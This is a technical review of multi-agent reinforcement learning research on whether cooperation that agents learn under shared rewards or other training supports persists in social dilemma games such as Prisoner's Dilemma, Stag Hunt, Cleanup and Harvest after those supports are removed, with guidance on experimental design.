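# Whether cooperation learned in multi-agent reinforcement learning survives the removal of shared rewards

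## Social dilemmas, shared rewards and what it means to remove them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs ("agents") that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Designers often want these agents to cooperate, and they commonly encourage it by rewarding cooperation during training. Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points; if both defect, each scores 1; if only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator 0. If training rewards each agent with the sum of both scores, each receives 6 when both cooperate, 4 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating then adds 2 to an agent's reward whatever the other does, and both agents can learn to do it. If the designer now rewards each agent for its own score alone, the rules of the game stay the same, but defecting earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating,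 again whatever the other does. Whether the cooperation lasts depends first on whether the agents are still learning.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Once training stops, the policy computes actions from observations without using the reward, unless the designer has included the reward scheme in what the agent observes.

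In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the next state of the environment depends on all the agents' actions, and each agent has its own reward function. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these settings by how the rewards relate. In the cooperative setting, all agents receive one common reward, and in the competitive setting, their rewards sum to zero. In the mixed-motive setting, each agent has an individual reward, which the game gives it for its own outcome, and these rewards partly agree and partly conflict. Social dilemmas belong to the mixed-motive setting.

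Learning is harder here than for a single agent because each agent's environment includes the other agents and so changes as they learn. Many experiments nevertheless use naive learners, each of which maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

### Three small games

Four letters describe the two-agent game above. R is the reward each agent gets when both cooperate, and P (punishment) what each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

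- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, so there is some reason to defect.

The two halves of the last condition are called greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss an agent avoids by defecting against a defector. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) fixes R = 3 and P = 1 and varies the other two payoffs to produce three games that differ only in greed and fear.

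| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Joint score when one defects (T + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 5.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. In Chicken, defecting against a cooperator scores half a point more than cooperating, but against a defector, an agent scores 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator scores one point less than cooperating, and the only reason to defect is that the other agent might.

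Definitions of a social dilemma differ. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) require that an agent's switch to cooperation raise the group's total whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken in the table meet this condition. The Stag Hunt narrowly fails it, because a lone cooperator and a defector score 2 in total, the same as two defectors. If each agent's reward is the sum of both scores, neither gains by being the first to leave mutual defection, so a summed reward encourages cooperation less in this version of Stag Hunt than in the other two games.

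### Cleanup and Harvest

Cooperating in a matrix game is a single move, but Leibo and colleagues argued that in most real dilemmas it is a long course of behaviour, so "cooperative" usually describes a policy rather than an action. Their sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which some policies count as cooperating and others as defecting. To check whether a game qualified, they trained policies of both kinds, played them against each other, and tested whether the average scores satisfied the four conditions above.

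Two such games recur in this literature. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe both in detail in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, for groups of five agents on a grid. In both games, an apple is worth 1 point to the agent that collects it, and agents can fine one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. The apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the water. Each episode starts past that point, so at least one agent has to clean before any can eat. Cleaning gives no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so an agent gets more reward by staying in the field as long as others clean.

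In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving some apples unpicked, because an apple regrows only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An agent that strips a patch bare gets all of those apples at once, but the whole group loses the patch for the rest of the episode.

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two agents, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram instead. It plots the reward one more agent would get by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of cooperators among the others. Greed means that defecting brings more reward than cooperating when many others cooperate, and fear means that it does so when few others cooperate. Neither game has a single "cooperate" action to count, so researchers testing whether cooperation lasts must choose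 another measure. Hughes and colleagues use the group's total reward, the amount of waste cleaned in Cleanup, and the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is early in the episode if the group ate everything at the start.

### Shared reward as a matrix

A shared reward gives an agent some or all of the reward that other agents receive. With two agents, each agent's training reward is 1 − w times its own reward plus w times its partner's, where w is the sharing weight. At w = 0, each agent is trained only on its own reward. At w = 1/2, both receive the average of the two rewards, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising w from 0 to 1/2 lowers a lone defector's training reward from 4 to 2 and raises the exploited cooperator's from 0 to 2.

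With n agents, the training rewards are r′ = M r, where r is the column of individual rewards and row i of the matrix M lists the weights that agent i's training reward gives to each agent's individual reward. With two agents, the rows are (1 − w, w) and (w, 1 − w). If M is the identity matrix, each agent receives only its own reward, as in the original selfish game. If every entry is 1/n, all agents receive the same team reward. Removing a shared reward means setting M back to the identity.

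*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) uses a matrix of this form but calls it T, which here denotes the temptation payoff. Matrix orientation differs between papers, so anyone reimplementing a published scheme should check it. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), row i holds what agent i gives away, so the weights in an agent's own training signal are in a column and the formula needs a transpose. Willis and colleagues (2023) also define rows as what each agent gives away, but print the product without the transpose. Omitting the transpose changes the incentives described unless the matrix is symmetric.

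In a common symmetric scheme, each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to seven-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents on individual rewards alone, adding agents one at a time. In Harvest, all five training runs did well with two to four agents but collapsed with five or more as the agents ate everything early. They then lowered s in steps. The group's average total reward in Harvest was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. Rewards are fully shared at s = 1/7, or about 0.14, so cooperation appeared well before that point.

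In one recorded run of Cleanup, an agent cleaned full-time and collected no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others collected. If M were set back to the identity, so that each agent kept only its own reward, that policy would earn nothing. Willis and colleagues did not test this. They added sharing to selfish agents, and in a second experiment compared new agents trained with and without it. The agents trained without sharing did not reach cooperation. These results show what sharing does during training, but not what would happen to the cleaner if sharing were later removed.

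### Three kinds of support

Shared reward is one of several training conditions that make cooperation more rewarding than it is in the original game. Any such condition is a support, and there are three kinds.

1. Shared reward, in whole or in part, as above.
2. Added rewards. These include reward shaping, which is extra reward meant to guide learning, and incentives that another party hands out. Baumann and colleagues add a "planning agent" that watches two learners and pays or fines them by up to 3 points. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent a bonus when its actions change what others do. Hughes and colleagues subtract reward from an agent that earns more or less than the rest of its group.
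3. Partner constraints, which limit whom an agent meets: play against copies, fixed teams, partner choice, or matching of like with like. If a rule pairs cooperators only with cooperators and defectors only with defectors, then in the Prisoner's Dilemma a cooperator earns 3 and a defector 1. The payoff of 4 still exists on paper, but no agent can reach it.

Removing a shared reward means that each agent receives only the reward it earns itself. Removing a bonus takes away reward that was never part of the game's own payoffs. Removing a partner constraint leaves the payoffs unchanged, but the agent starts to meet partners that the constraint excluded during training.

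Designers do this because selfish learners usually end up defecting. Sandholm and Crites studied reinforcement learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as early as 1996. In Baker's summary of the work that followed, a learner learns to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat partner, which copies the learner's last move, but two learners facing each other often settle into mutual defection. His own selfish baseline also settled into defection. In Cleanup and Harvest, the baseline learners of Hughes and colleagues failed to reach good outcomes for the group.

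Whether agents learn to defect depends on the game and on the size of their neural networks. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or a hit kept the rival away for long, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. Agents with larger networks fired more, which the researchers attributed to aiming being harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves get more reward by catching prey together, agents with larger networks cooperated more. So if agents stay peaceful after a support for cooperation is removed, it could be because defecting would not increase their reward or because they have not learned how to do it.

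A team reward has drawbacks, which is one reason to remove it. Du and colleagues explain that a single shared reward does not distinguish the agent whose action earned it from an agent that did nothing useful, so idle agents are rewarded too. In 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues, partial sharing gave better results than a full team reward in both Cleanup and Harvest.

### Two tests behind one word

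The claim that cooperation "survives" the removal of a support can mean one of two things, and evidence for one may give no support to the other.

In a frozen test, the experimenter removes the reward sharing and holds the policy's parameters fixed. An ordinary policy does not observe its reward, so setting the sharing matrix M to the identity cannot change its actions. Two frozen agents that learned to cooperate under a team reward will therefore, by construction, play each other exactly as before. The test becomes informative when something the policy does observe also changes, such as a new partner, an unfamiliar situation, or the reward scheme itself if the policy takes it as input. Baker uses policies that take the reward scheme as input. He draws a new sharing matrix for every episode and shows each agent a noisy copy, then evaluates the trained policies with M set to the identity and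 the noise removed. A frozen test measures the policy as it stands, including how easily a defector can exploit it.

In a continued-learning test, the experimenter removes the support and continues training with individual rewards. The agents try other actions, and the updates reinforce those that now earn more reward. Baumann and colleagues ran this test by switching off their planning agent partway through training, and cooperation lasted in some of their games but not in others. The frozen and continued-learning tests can give very different results for an agent that always cooperates. If the agent is frozen and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, it scores 3 in every round. If it keeps learning, it eventually tries defecting, receives 4, and becomes more likely to defect again.

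The drift towards defection can be slow to show. Each learner in Baumann and colleagues' work has one parameter θ, which sets its probability of cooperating at p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ). In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the table, greed and fear both equal 1, so on individual rewards the slope of an agent's expected score with respect to θ is −p(1 − p), whatever its partner does. The slope is always negative, so gradient updates always push towards defection, but its size is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If a pair cooperates 99 times in 100 when the support ends, each agent's θ will at first fall about 25 times more slowly than it would at even odds, and a short run could easily be mistaken for lasting cooperation.

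Many published experiments train one group of agents with a support, such as a shared reward, and another without it, and report that the first group cooperates more. This shows that the support works while it is in place, but not whether cooperation survives its removal, because no agent in the comparison loses a support it had.

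## Predicting from the payoffs whether cooperation can last

Before removing shared rewards, an experimenter can use the payoffs to predict whether cooperation will last. The prediction depends on whether mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the game without shared rewards, meaning that no agent could score more by changing only its own policy. If it is, an agent that tries defecting against cooperators gains nothing and has no reason to continue. If it is not, at least one agent can gain by defecting and will tend to discover this as it learns. The prediction applies only to agents that keep learning after the shared rewards are removed.

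In a single round between two agents, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium exactly when there is no greed, meaning T is no larger than R. Of the three games in the earlier table, only Stag Hunt meets this condition. With more agents, the same check applies at the end of the Schelling diagram where all the others cooperate. If the remaining agent would get more there by defecting, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

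### Equilibria found and equilibria created

In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and selfish learners can end up at either. Because cooperation is already an equilibrium, a designer can use temporary support to steer learners to it, then withdraw the support without making defection the better choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared reward makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but cooperation stops being one when the sharing ends.

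Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure this difference by adding α times the group's total reward to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In a finite game, it is zero when the original game already has such an equilibrium and positive when the added reward is needed to create one.

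The selfishness level of a two-agent dilemma is a lone defector's gain divided by the group's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector gains 1 and the total falls from 6 to 4, so the level is 1/2. In Chicken, the defector gains 0.5 and the total falls by 0.5, so the level is 1. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector gains nothing, so the level is 0. For two agents, α is equivalent to a sharing weight of w = α / (1 + 2α), which is 1/4, 1/3 and 0 in these games, respectively. Apt and Schäfer also prove that raising α further never undoes the equilibrium, and that the level stays the same if all payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant or increased by a constant. Rescaling the rewards between training and testing therefore does not affect the prediction.

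The threshold depends on how a support combines the agents' rewards. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) set each agent's objective to the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the logarithm of its partner's, which penalises outcomes that leave one agent with very little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium at α = log(T/R) / log(R/S), which is about 0.38 for the Chicken payoffs used here. In Stag Hunt the threshold is again zero. Taking logarithms does not change which of two payoffs is larger, so once α returns to zero, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the same games as under the original payoffs.

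The same distinction applies to other supports for cooperation. Potential-based shaping adds rewards designed to leave a game's equilibria unchanged, so it can only help agents find an equilibrium the game already has. A rule that matches cooperators with cooperators can make cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only while the rule applies.

### The three games with a sharing weight

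Sharing does not affect the outcomes in which both agents do the same thing, so mutual cooperation still gives each a training reward of 3 and mutual defection 1. A lone defector's training reward becomes (1 − w)T + wS, and a lone cooperator's becomes (1 − w)S + wT. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. Subtracting the expected training reward for defecting from that for cooperating gives:

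gain from cooperating = w(T − S) − q × greed − (1 − q) × fear

Sharing thus adds w(T − S) to the value of cooperating relative to defecting, whatever the partner does. Greed offsets this gain in proportion to how often the partner cooperates, and fear in proportion to how often it defects. Cooperating is the better choice against any partner once w exceeds max(greed, fear)/(T − S).

| Game | Gain from cooperating | Cooperation is better whatever the partner does | Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | At w = 0, cooperating pays if |
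|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4w − 1 | w > 1/4 | w ≥ 1/4 | never |
| Chicken | 1 + 1.5w − 1.5q | w > 1/3 | w ≥ 1/3 | q < 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2q + 2w − 1 | w > 1/2 | any w | q > 1/2 |

Of the three games, Stag Hunt needs the most reward sharing before cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does, but it is also the only one in which mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium without sharing. The amount of sharing a game needs is therefore a poor predictor of whether cooperation will last after sharing is removed.

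The formula also predicts the effect of removing only part of the shared reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lowering w from 1/2 to 0.3 reduces the gain from cooperating from 1 to 0.2, so cooperation is still the better choice. Defection becomes better only when w falls below 1/4. An experimenter who stops at 0.3 and reports that cooperation lasted has not lowered w enough to test that claim.

### Setting the weight to zero

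With w at zero, defecting is again the better choice in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Chicken, the gain from cooperating is 1 − 1.5q, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates. If the partner always cooperates, an agent scores half a point less by cooperating than by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not stable. If the partner cooperates with probability 2/3, both actions score about 2.67 on average. Two agents that each cooperate with probability 2/3 are therefore in a mixed equilibrium, where both agents randomise. They both cooperate in the same round 4/9 of the time.

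Two separately trained learners are unlikely to stay at this mixed equilibrium. If one cooperates slightly more than 2/3 of the time, the other gains by defecting more, which makes it worthwhile for the first to cooperate even more. This continues until one always cooperates and the other always defects. A single network that plays both sides cannot split into a cooperator and a defector, and if it treats the other side as fixed when it updates, it moves towards 2/3 instead. The effect of removing shared rewards in Chicken may therefore depend on whether the agents share parameters.

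A loss of cooperation may also be hard to see in the scores. When one agent always defects and the other always cooperates, they earn 5.5 together, only 8% less than the 6 they would earn from mutual cooperation. An experimenter who records only the group's total reward could easily miss the defection, so it is worth recording the actions too.

In Stag Hunt, the gain from cooperating rather than defecting is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating therefore gives a higher expected reward when the partner cooperates more than half the time. If each agent cooperates 90% of the time when reward sharing ends, their own rewards lead them to cooperate more, but if each cooperates only 40% of the time, they learn to defect. Removing shared rewards too early can therefore end cooperation even in a game where cooperation is an equilibrium.

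Sharing also makes cooperation easier to reach, because the same formula gives a break-even point of 1/2 − w instead of 1/2. At w = 0.25, an agent gains by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Sharing on one side can be enough. Suppose one agent has w = 1/2 and its partner is selfish. The first agent's gain from cooperating is 2q, which is positive unless its partner never cooperates, so it learns to cooperate. Once it cooperates more than half the time, its partner also gains by cooperating.

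Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found that among naive learners, making a single agent care about its partners' rewards can raise both the probability that the group reaches a good outcome and that agent's own long-run payoff. They also found the effect in more complex games, including some in which agents learn from raw pixels. They compared prosocial with selfish learners, so their result supports the claim that sharing rewards helps agents find a cooperative equilibrium, but they did not test whether agents stay there after the sharing ends.

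### When agents meet repeatedly

The analysis so far treats each round separately. If agents meet again and can remember what happened, defecting now can reduce an agent's later reward, so cooperation can be an equilibrium even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose both agents cooperate until one defects, after which both defect permanently. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, which has a discounted total of 3 / (1 − γ). An agent that defects now earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ / (1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

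γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 1/3.

With these payoffs, tit-for-tat gives the same threshold. Reinforcement learning experiments usually set γ far higher than 1/3, so the discount factor is rarely too low for cooperation to last.

However, cooperation can last only if the game has no known last round. In a known last round, defecting can't affect later rounds, so a selfish agent defects. Since that defection is certain, the agent has no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude that a matrix game repeated a fixed number of times needs just as much reward sharing as a single round.

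More important for removal tests, the policies have to react to defection. A policy that always cooperates gives a defecting partner 4 points every round, so defecting never leaves the partner worse off, whatever the value of γ. Training on a team reward tends to produce such policies. At w = 1/2, an agent facing a defector gets a training reward of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so training discourages retaliation unless it brings the partner back to cooperation. And if both agents almost always cooperate, each gets little practice at responding to a defector. The shared reward can therefore establish cooperation without training the reactions needed to sustain it. Some training methods try to teach agents this reciprocity directly.

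In Chicken, the threat of permanent defection gives an even lower threshold, γ ≥ 1/5, but an agent facing a defector scores only 1 by punishing, compared with 2 by cooperating. Agents that continue learning on individual rewards may therefore learn to stop punishing.

Repetition also leaves the bad outcomes possible. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Willis and colleagues note that infinite repetition creates infinitely many equilibria, over which agents may disagree. Which one learners reach depends on how they learn. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. The agent remembers only the last round. The paper identifies several policies on which learning can settle and shows convergence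 to a particular cooperative one. But the agent learns by playing against itself, which is a partner constraint, so the proof does not show that two independent learners would reach that policy, or keep it if the constraint ended.

### Measuring how much sharing a dilemma needs

Willis and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard than Apt and Schäfer. They count a dilemma as resolved only when cooperating is the better choice for every agent whatever the others do. Each agent keeps a share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that agents can keep with the dilemma still resolved. For the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, s* is 3/4, so each agent gives away 1/4 of its reward, which matches the sharing weight calculated above.

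Larger groups usually have to share more. In one extension of this Prisoner's Dilemma to n agents, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and provides 3 points, split equally among the others. The formula is then s* = 3 / (n + 2), so three agents can each keep up to 3/5 of their reward, seven can keep 1/3 and ten can keep 1/4. Each recipient has less to give back in a larger group because the benefit of cooperating is split among more agents.

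Equal sharing is wasteful when agents affect only a few others. Suppose instead that each agent's cooperation gives all 3 points to the next agent in a ring. If each agent passes a quarter of its reward to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, cooperating breaks even for everyone, however large the ring. Passing more than a quarter makes cooperating strictly better than defecting. Willis and colleagues find such schemes with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The program maximises the smallest share any agent keeps, subject to the condition that no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do. The number of combinations of the others' actions doubles with each added agent. On a laptop, their solver took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for seventeen, so the method suits small matrix games.

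These figures measure how strongly a support must act during training, but they do not by themselves predict what happens after it ends. In the 2023 paper's versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt, whose payoffs differ from those used here, s* is 2/3 for both games, but mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without sharing only in Stag Hunt. The selfishness level is also zero only in Stag Hunt, so checking whether it is zero is a better way to predict the result of removal.

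### Thresholds in Harvest and Clean Up

Games with many steps have no small payoff matrix to solve, so in their 2025 work Willis and colleagues estimated s* by training agents. They lowered s, the share each agent keeps, in the steps described earlier, and trained for 9,000 episodes at each step with five random seeds. They took s* to be the largest s whose final total reward was not significantly worse than the best result, at a threshold of p = 0.1.

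| Environment | Agents | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 ≤ s* < 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 ≤ s* < 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none: sharing did not raise the total |

At s = 0.29 in Harvest, an apple that another agent collects is worth about two fifths as much to an agent as one it collects itself. At s = 0.25 in Clean Up, it is worth half as much. These boundaries are approximate because there were only five seeds. In Clean Up, average total reward was 4,173 at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25. The test rejected the higher s with a p-value of 0.06, but would have accepted it at a stricter threshold of 0.05. Willis and colleagues say that more seeds or longer training might change the results slightly.

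They also checked whether each game was a dilemma, which is closer to what a removal test needs. They took policies trained without sharing as defectors and policies trained at s* as cooperators, combined them in every proportion, and measured the individual rewards over 225 episodes for each mixture. In Harvest, an agent always earned more with the defecting policy, however many of the others cooperated. Full cooperation between these policies is therefore not an equilibrium of the original game, and it would probably erode if the agents kept learning on their own rewards.

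This check covers only the policies that were in the mixture. A different policy might respond to overharvesting and make it unprofitable, just as punishment makes defection unprofitable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A game could also pass the check because the chosen defector was weak. A stricter check would freeze all but one of the cooperators and train the remaining agent on its own reward. If that agent learned to earn more than it did by cooperating, the group would not be at an equilibrium.

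### Lowering sharing may not retrace the path

No run in the 2025 experiment reduced sharing after cooperation had appeared, so the result does not show that cooperative agents will return to selfishness once s rises above s*.

The matrix games show why it can matter whether w is rising or falling. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from cooperating changes sign at w = 1/4 in both directions. In Stag Hunt, when agents almost always defect, w must be close to 1/2 before cooperating earns more reward than defecting. Once they almost always cooperate, cooperating still earns more even if the designer reduces w to zero. An experimenter who only raised w would find a threshold near 1/2 and might wrongly expect cooperation to collapse below it.

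Some evidence suggests that the starting point matters in Harvest and Clean Up too. In their second experiment, Willis and colleagues started from policies that had learned the environment alone and never met another agent. These reached cooperation even when each agent kept a share of its reward slightly above the estimated s*, though more slowly. This suggests a range of s in which learners that start out selfish stay selfish while others become cooperative. Testing whether established cooperation would last through that range, or beyond it, would require increasing s step by step from a cooperative start.

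### When learning misses the equilibrium

An equilibrium is a point where learning could stop, but learners may not reach it. The selfish learners that Baumann and colleagues trained in Stag Hunt began by cooperating with probability 0.25. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004%, the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in Stag Hunt. The formula above explains why: at q = 0.25, an agent in Stag Hunt earns half a point less on average by cooperating than by defecting. When the experimenters instead used a planning agent to bring learners to cooperation and then switched it off, cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the equilibrium check predicts.

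There may also be several good equilibria and nothing to determine which one the agents reach. Willis and colleagues construct a three-agent game in which the group earns most when exactly two agents cooperate. With enough equal sharing, each of the three ways to arrange this is an equilibrium, but the agents still have to settle which one will defect. Even if there is only one good equilibrium, the agents may not reach it if one of them expects another to deviate.

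In Externality Mushrooms, cooperation benefits even a selfish agent but is hard to learn. Red mushrooms give 1 point to the agent that eats them, while green ones give 2 points divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A selfish agent therefore does better in the long run by eating green mushrooms, because it receives part of the reward when others eat the additional green ones. But that reward arrives many steps later, and agents placed directly in the five-agent game learned to eat almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began alone and gained companions one at a time learned to eat more green ones, with no reward sharing. With fewer agents, each gets a larger part of a green mushroom's 2 points, which made the benefit easier to discover. This support was temporary, but the agents were still more cooperative at the end of training, when all five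 were present.

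## Setting up the comparison and testing frozen policies

To test the effect of removing shared rewards, an experimenter first trains agents with those rewards until they cooperate, then saves their parameters as a checkpoint. A sound design compares five arms, which are groups of runs that differ in one condition. All but the first arm start from the checkpoint.

| Arm | Support after the checkpoint | Learning after the checkpoint | What the arm is for |
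|---|---|---|---|
| Never supported | none at any time | yes | Rules out that the agents would have cooperated anyway |
| Support kept, frozen | on | no | Gives the level of cooperation before removal |
| Support removed, frozen | off | no | Tests whether the policy's actions depend directly on the support |
| Support removed, learning | off | yes | Tests whether individual rewards sustain the cooperation |
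| Support kept, learning | on | yes | Rules out that further training alone ended the cooperation |

The effect of removing shared rewards on agents that keep learning is the difference in cooperation between the last two arms. Suppose agents cooperate in 95% of rounds at the checkpoint and in 60% after further training on individual rewards. If cooperation falls to 65% among agents that keep training on shared rewards, removing those rewards accounts for only 5 of the 35 points lost.

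Agents that never had the support need as much total training as the others, counting the time the others spent with it. If they end up cooperating just as often, the support may not have contributed to the cooperation seen after its removal. Twenty runs from one checkpoint show how reliably that set of policies keeps cooperating, but drawing conclusions about the support itself requires checkpoints from several independent training runs.

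### Cooperation can fade with the support still on

*After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows why the comparison needs a control that keeps training with the support on, which is easy to skip because the incentives don't change. The researchers took policies they had checked were cooperative and kept training them in the same game. In MinEx, one of their games, two agents each produce two goods and can specialise and exchange. Cooperation backed by the threat of permanent retaliation is an equilibrium in all three versions of MinEx they used, so the payoffs give no reason to expect cooperation to collapse.

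Whether cooperation lasted depended on how the learning algorithm used a critic, a network that many algorithms train to predict future reward and so help judge whether an action turned out better than expected. When the critic shared layers with the policy, 30 of 60 runs lost cooperation. Multiplying every reward by 4 doesn't change the game's equilibria, but all 60 runs then lost cooperation. At a quarter of the original rewards, only 2 did. When Hao and colleagues stopped the critic's errors from altering the shared layers, at most 4 of 60 runs lost cooperation at any reward scale, and without a critic none did.

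They also built a small two-agent version of Clean Up. With Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the size of each update, every run lost cooperation, with or without a critic. With plain gradient descent, cooperation failed only in 11 of the 20 runs with the shared layers and the largest rewards. An agent in this game may give up more reward by cleaning than it gains, so incentives could have contributed to the collapse under Adam. But the rewards were the same with both optimisers, and an experimenter who changed optimiser while removing a support could easily blame the wrong change.

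Cooperation can also peak and decline within a single training run. In the Harvest experiments in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the group's total reward under two comparison methods rose quickly, then fell and settled well below its peak, even though the reward scheme did not change. If an experimenter had removed part of the reward scheme at the peak checkpoint, the later decline would have looked like an effect of the removal.

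Exploration could also cause cooperation to collapse. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this collapse to the random actions that agents take to learn, whose effects accumulate when many agents train one network. Restarting training often resets the exploration rate to a high value, so both learning arms should use the same exploration schedule.

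### Restarting the learning

A critic trained on shared rewards makes wrong predictions once the sharing stops. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier table, a critic trained on the sum of both scores predicts 6 for a round of mutual cooperation, but the agent now receives 3. The first policy updates are then noisy, and cooperation could suffer for reasons unrelated to incentives. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by first training only the critic on the new rewards while the policy stays fixed. Hao and colleagues use a similar warm-up. The control arm should also get one, so that the arms differ only in the reward.

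Tang and colleagues also use both a frozen and a learning stage, which few studies do. They train policies under many altered reward schemes, including shared reward, score the frozen policies in the original game, and continue training the best ones there. All their games resemble Stag Hunt in having a cooperative equilibrium that selfish learners tend to miss.

One of these games is a two-player version of Agar.io, in which each player controls cells that grow by eating smaller ones. The players hunt more efficiently together, but the larger player can eat the smaller one. In the standard version, the best policy was trained on a fully shared reward. It cooperated 2.2 times per episode, and 2.0 times after further training on individual rewards. But a population trained only on individual rewards reached 1.9, so the shared reward may have added little.

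In a harsher version, where losing mass carries no penalty, the never-supported population did not cooperate. The best policy there came from training without the bonus for eating the other player. It cooperated 1.6 times per episode, and 2.0 times after Tang and colleagues restored the bonus and continued training. This is better evidence that cooperation persisted after a support was removed, though the support was not shared reward. Both results come from three seeds, and neither has a control that continued training with the support in place.

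### When a frozen test is empty

An ordinary policy does not observe its reward, so if its parameters, partners and environment stay the same, removing the shared reward changes only the score the experimenter records.

Such a test is therefore guaranteed to show "100% of cooperation retained". It can still catch mistakes. If behaviour changes by more than sampling noise, some information about the reward is reaching the policy, perhaps through a score display in the observation. Scoring the frozen policies on individual rewards can also show which agents give up reward by cooperating, such as a full-time cleaner that earns nothing.

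Psychologists use a related test for habits. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the food then loses its value. A rat acting out of habit should keep pressing, because the loss of value affects the food and not the action. Its pressing is therefore not evidence that it still wants the food. Likewise, if a frozen policy keeps cooperating, that is not evidence that cooperation still benefits the agent.

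An experimenter can make the frozen test informative by describing the incentives to the policy, changing its partners, or using a policy whose memory lets it adapt during an episode. The third option works only if something the policy remembers has changed.

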